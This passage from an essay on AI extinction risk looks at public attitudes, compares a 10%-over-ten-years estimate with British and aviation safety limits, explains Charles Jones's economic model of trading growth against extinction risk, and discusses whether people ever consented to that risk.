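People may also think the danger is mainly to others. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought so for the average American. In the Yahoo survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity and 32% expected it to be mostly bad for their own lives. Most of these people were probably thinking of harms such as lost jobs, which might well not affect them. But someone who thinks about extinction in the same way has misunderstood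 it, because extinction would kill everyone.

SmarterArticles, a blog, argues that the belief has had almost no effect on behaviour. It points out that the largest protest about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and it says "nothing happened" in the weeks after Hubinger's post. Some of its evidence is weak. It notes that AI was missing from Gallup's March list of Americans' worries, but AI wasn't among the 16 categories Gallup offered. The blog also cites Pew polls in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026. If people were getting used to AI's dangers in general, that share should have fallen.

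Some people may have done nothing because they thought the warnings were insincere. The same blog reports that about half of respondents to Politico's September poll thought the AI leaders believed what they said. If that summary is accurate, it partly answers the question about sincerity that other polls left out, and doubts about the leaders' sincerity can explain only some of the inaction.

Neither the alarm nor the inaction shows what effect quoting odds has, because nobody controlled who heard them. Researchers could send one group a news story containing a 10% figure every week for three months, send another group the same stories without the figure, and ask both which laws they would support. If people habituate to the figure, any extra support in the first group should fade over the weeks. If numbing is the main problem, the figure should make little difference even in the first week.

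### Risks that regulators tolerate

Regulators have set limits on how much risk is acceptable. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same each year, so we can compare it with those limits.

In February 1988, following a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a comparison of nuclear risks with others. HSE considered the argument that public discussion of such risks "simply provokes objections" to things that don't really bother people. It answered that many people were bothered, and that the public ought to have an accurate account of the important risks and how industry controls them.

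HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended this approach to other industries. The limit usually quoted from it, for a member of the public living with an industrial hazard, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. A yearly risk of 1.05% is 105 times that. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be slightly over the limit.

Even when a risk is just below the limit, the operator has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE treats a risk as broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million a year.

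Other industries have stricter standards for the worst accidents:

| Standard | Limit | How many times higher 1.05% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| British public, death from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year | 105 |
| British nuclear site, accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1,050 |
| Airline passenger, catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems | About 1 in 200,000 a year | 2,100 |
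| Bridge, serious structural failure | 1 in 100,000 over 50 years | 52,500 |

The aviation figure in the table is based on American and European rules, which allow each kind of catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators set that limit by assuming about a hundred such kinds, so the limit for all of them together is about one in 10 million per flight hour. The table's figure is for a passenger who spends 50 hours a year in the air, and it leaves out pilot error and bad weather.

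The bridge figure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. It is close to the European design standard for structures whose collapse would have very serious consequences. For ordinary buildings, the same standard allows about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years.

Some of these limits cap one person's chance of dying, and others cap the chance of an accident. The chance of extinction can be compared with either kind, because it is also each person's chance of dying from extinction.

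Engineers base their figures on tests and accident records, while Hubinger's is a personal judgement, so "105 times" sounds more exact than it is. That uncertainty doesn't help the companies much. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that British regulators sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable whether or not anyone can quantify them. A company could not get permission to open a plant by arguing that nobody knew whether its chance of exploding was 0.001% or 10%.

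A stronger objection is that regulators also weigh benefits, and AI might bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant, such as a cure for cancer. If so, perhaps people should accept a larger risk to get them.

### How much risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long a planner who cares equally about everybody should leave it running.

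He starts with how much Americans value staying alive. By common estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The growth adds 10%, so at first the AI is worth running. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain from growth.

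How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Under a common assumption called log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the AI has had a one-in-three chance of killing them all. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that people's wellbeing can't rise above a certain ceiling however rich they become, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

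At a risk of 2% a year, the planner never switches the AI on, because 2% of six is 12%, more than the 10% gained. The dividing line is about 1.67% a year, or 15% over ten years. Hubinger's 1.05% is below it, but he gave that figure as a minimum. A 25% chance of extinction within ten years is well above the line, so on Jones's assumptions a leader who believed that estimate should stop at once.

Jones also considers an AI that carries a one-time risk on the day people first use it. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Unlimited wealth" means everyone immediately has as much as they could ever want.

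| How fast extra money loses its appeal | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth, and yearly deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. A longer life justifies a much larger risk, because the planner is then accepting one risk of death to reduce another. Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. So two people could agree with all of Jones's reasoning and still disagree about a 10% risk of extinction if one expects AI to double the human lifespan and the other expects it only to make people rich.

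Some of the results are hard to believe. If the planner gives much more weight to future generations and AI halves the death rate, almost any risk below 90% counts as worth taking. A reader could reasonably distrust the method because of this.

Jones doesn't claim to have found the right answer, and says he made up the yearly risks. His planner can only choose between using the AI now and never using it. He notes that it might be better to wait, as people who want a slowdown propose, if safety research could lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, because in the second case the survivors could rebuild.

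Growiec and Prettner later asked a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that, with a realistic aversion to risk, the wealth from AI can't make up for the danger of extinction unless wellbeing has no upper limit. Even then, the planner in their model would pay a remarkable amount to make AI safer. Jones has since also considered cost, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

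### People who never agreed

The strongest objection to using Jones's figures to defend an AI company is that his planner adds up everyone's gains and losses without asking anyone's permission. A 4% risk might be a good bet for the average person, but that doesn't give Altman the right to take it on her behalf.

Existing safety rules make some allowance for consent. HSE tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers in dangerous jobs, ten times its limit for the public. Workers know something about the danger and are paid to face it, while people living near a chemical plant did not choose its risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. Later researchers thought that dread explained much of the difference, but AI also provokes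 a lot of dread.

If asked, people would also accept different levels of risk. Jones points out that those with little money have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk than the rich. By the same reasoning, the heads of AI companies, who are among the richest people alive, should be among the least willing to risk their lives for higher consumption. If they are willing, they presumably hope for something else, such as power, fame or a much longer life.

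Consent can't mean giving each person a veto, because requiring all eight billion people to agree would block every technology with any global risk, including some that save lives. A pause also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure.

Elected governments are the usual substitute for individual consent. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reported that Russell wants world leaders to decide together and believes the heads of the largest AI companies already understand the danger. Congress could permit or forbid a gamble on behalf of Americans, but not on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, who would die in the same catastrophe. An international agreement would come closer to consent, though some governments that signed it would not be democratic.

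### Accepting a risk by argument and by habit

A reader of Jones might expect AI to double the human lifespan and conclude that a 10% risk is worth taking. She would be accepting the risk because of an argument, and she could say which benefit persuaded her and how large the risk would have to be to change her mind. Critics could reply that she has overestimated the benefit or ignored the people who never agreed to the risk.

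Someone who accepts the risk by habit has no estimate at which he would stop. If his estimate rose from 10% to 20%, he would carry on as before, because his decision never depended on it. Musk may have been close to this in 2025, when he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly.

An explicit argument can still be a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Most people would reject that reasoning as soon as they heard it. But they can't judge a speaker's reasons for thinking the risk is worth taking if the speaker only says "10%".
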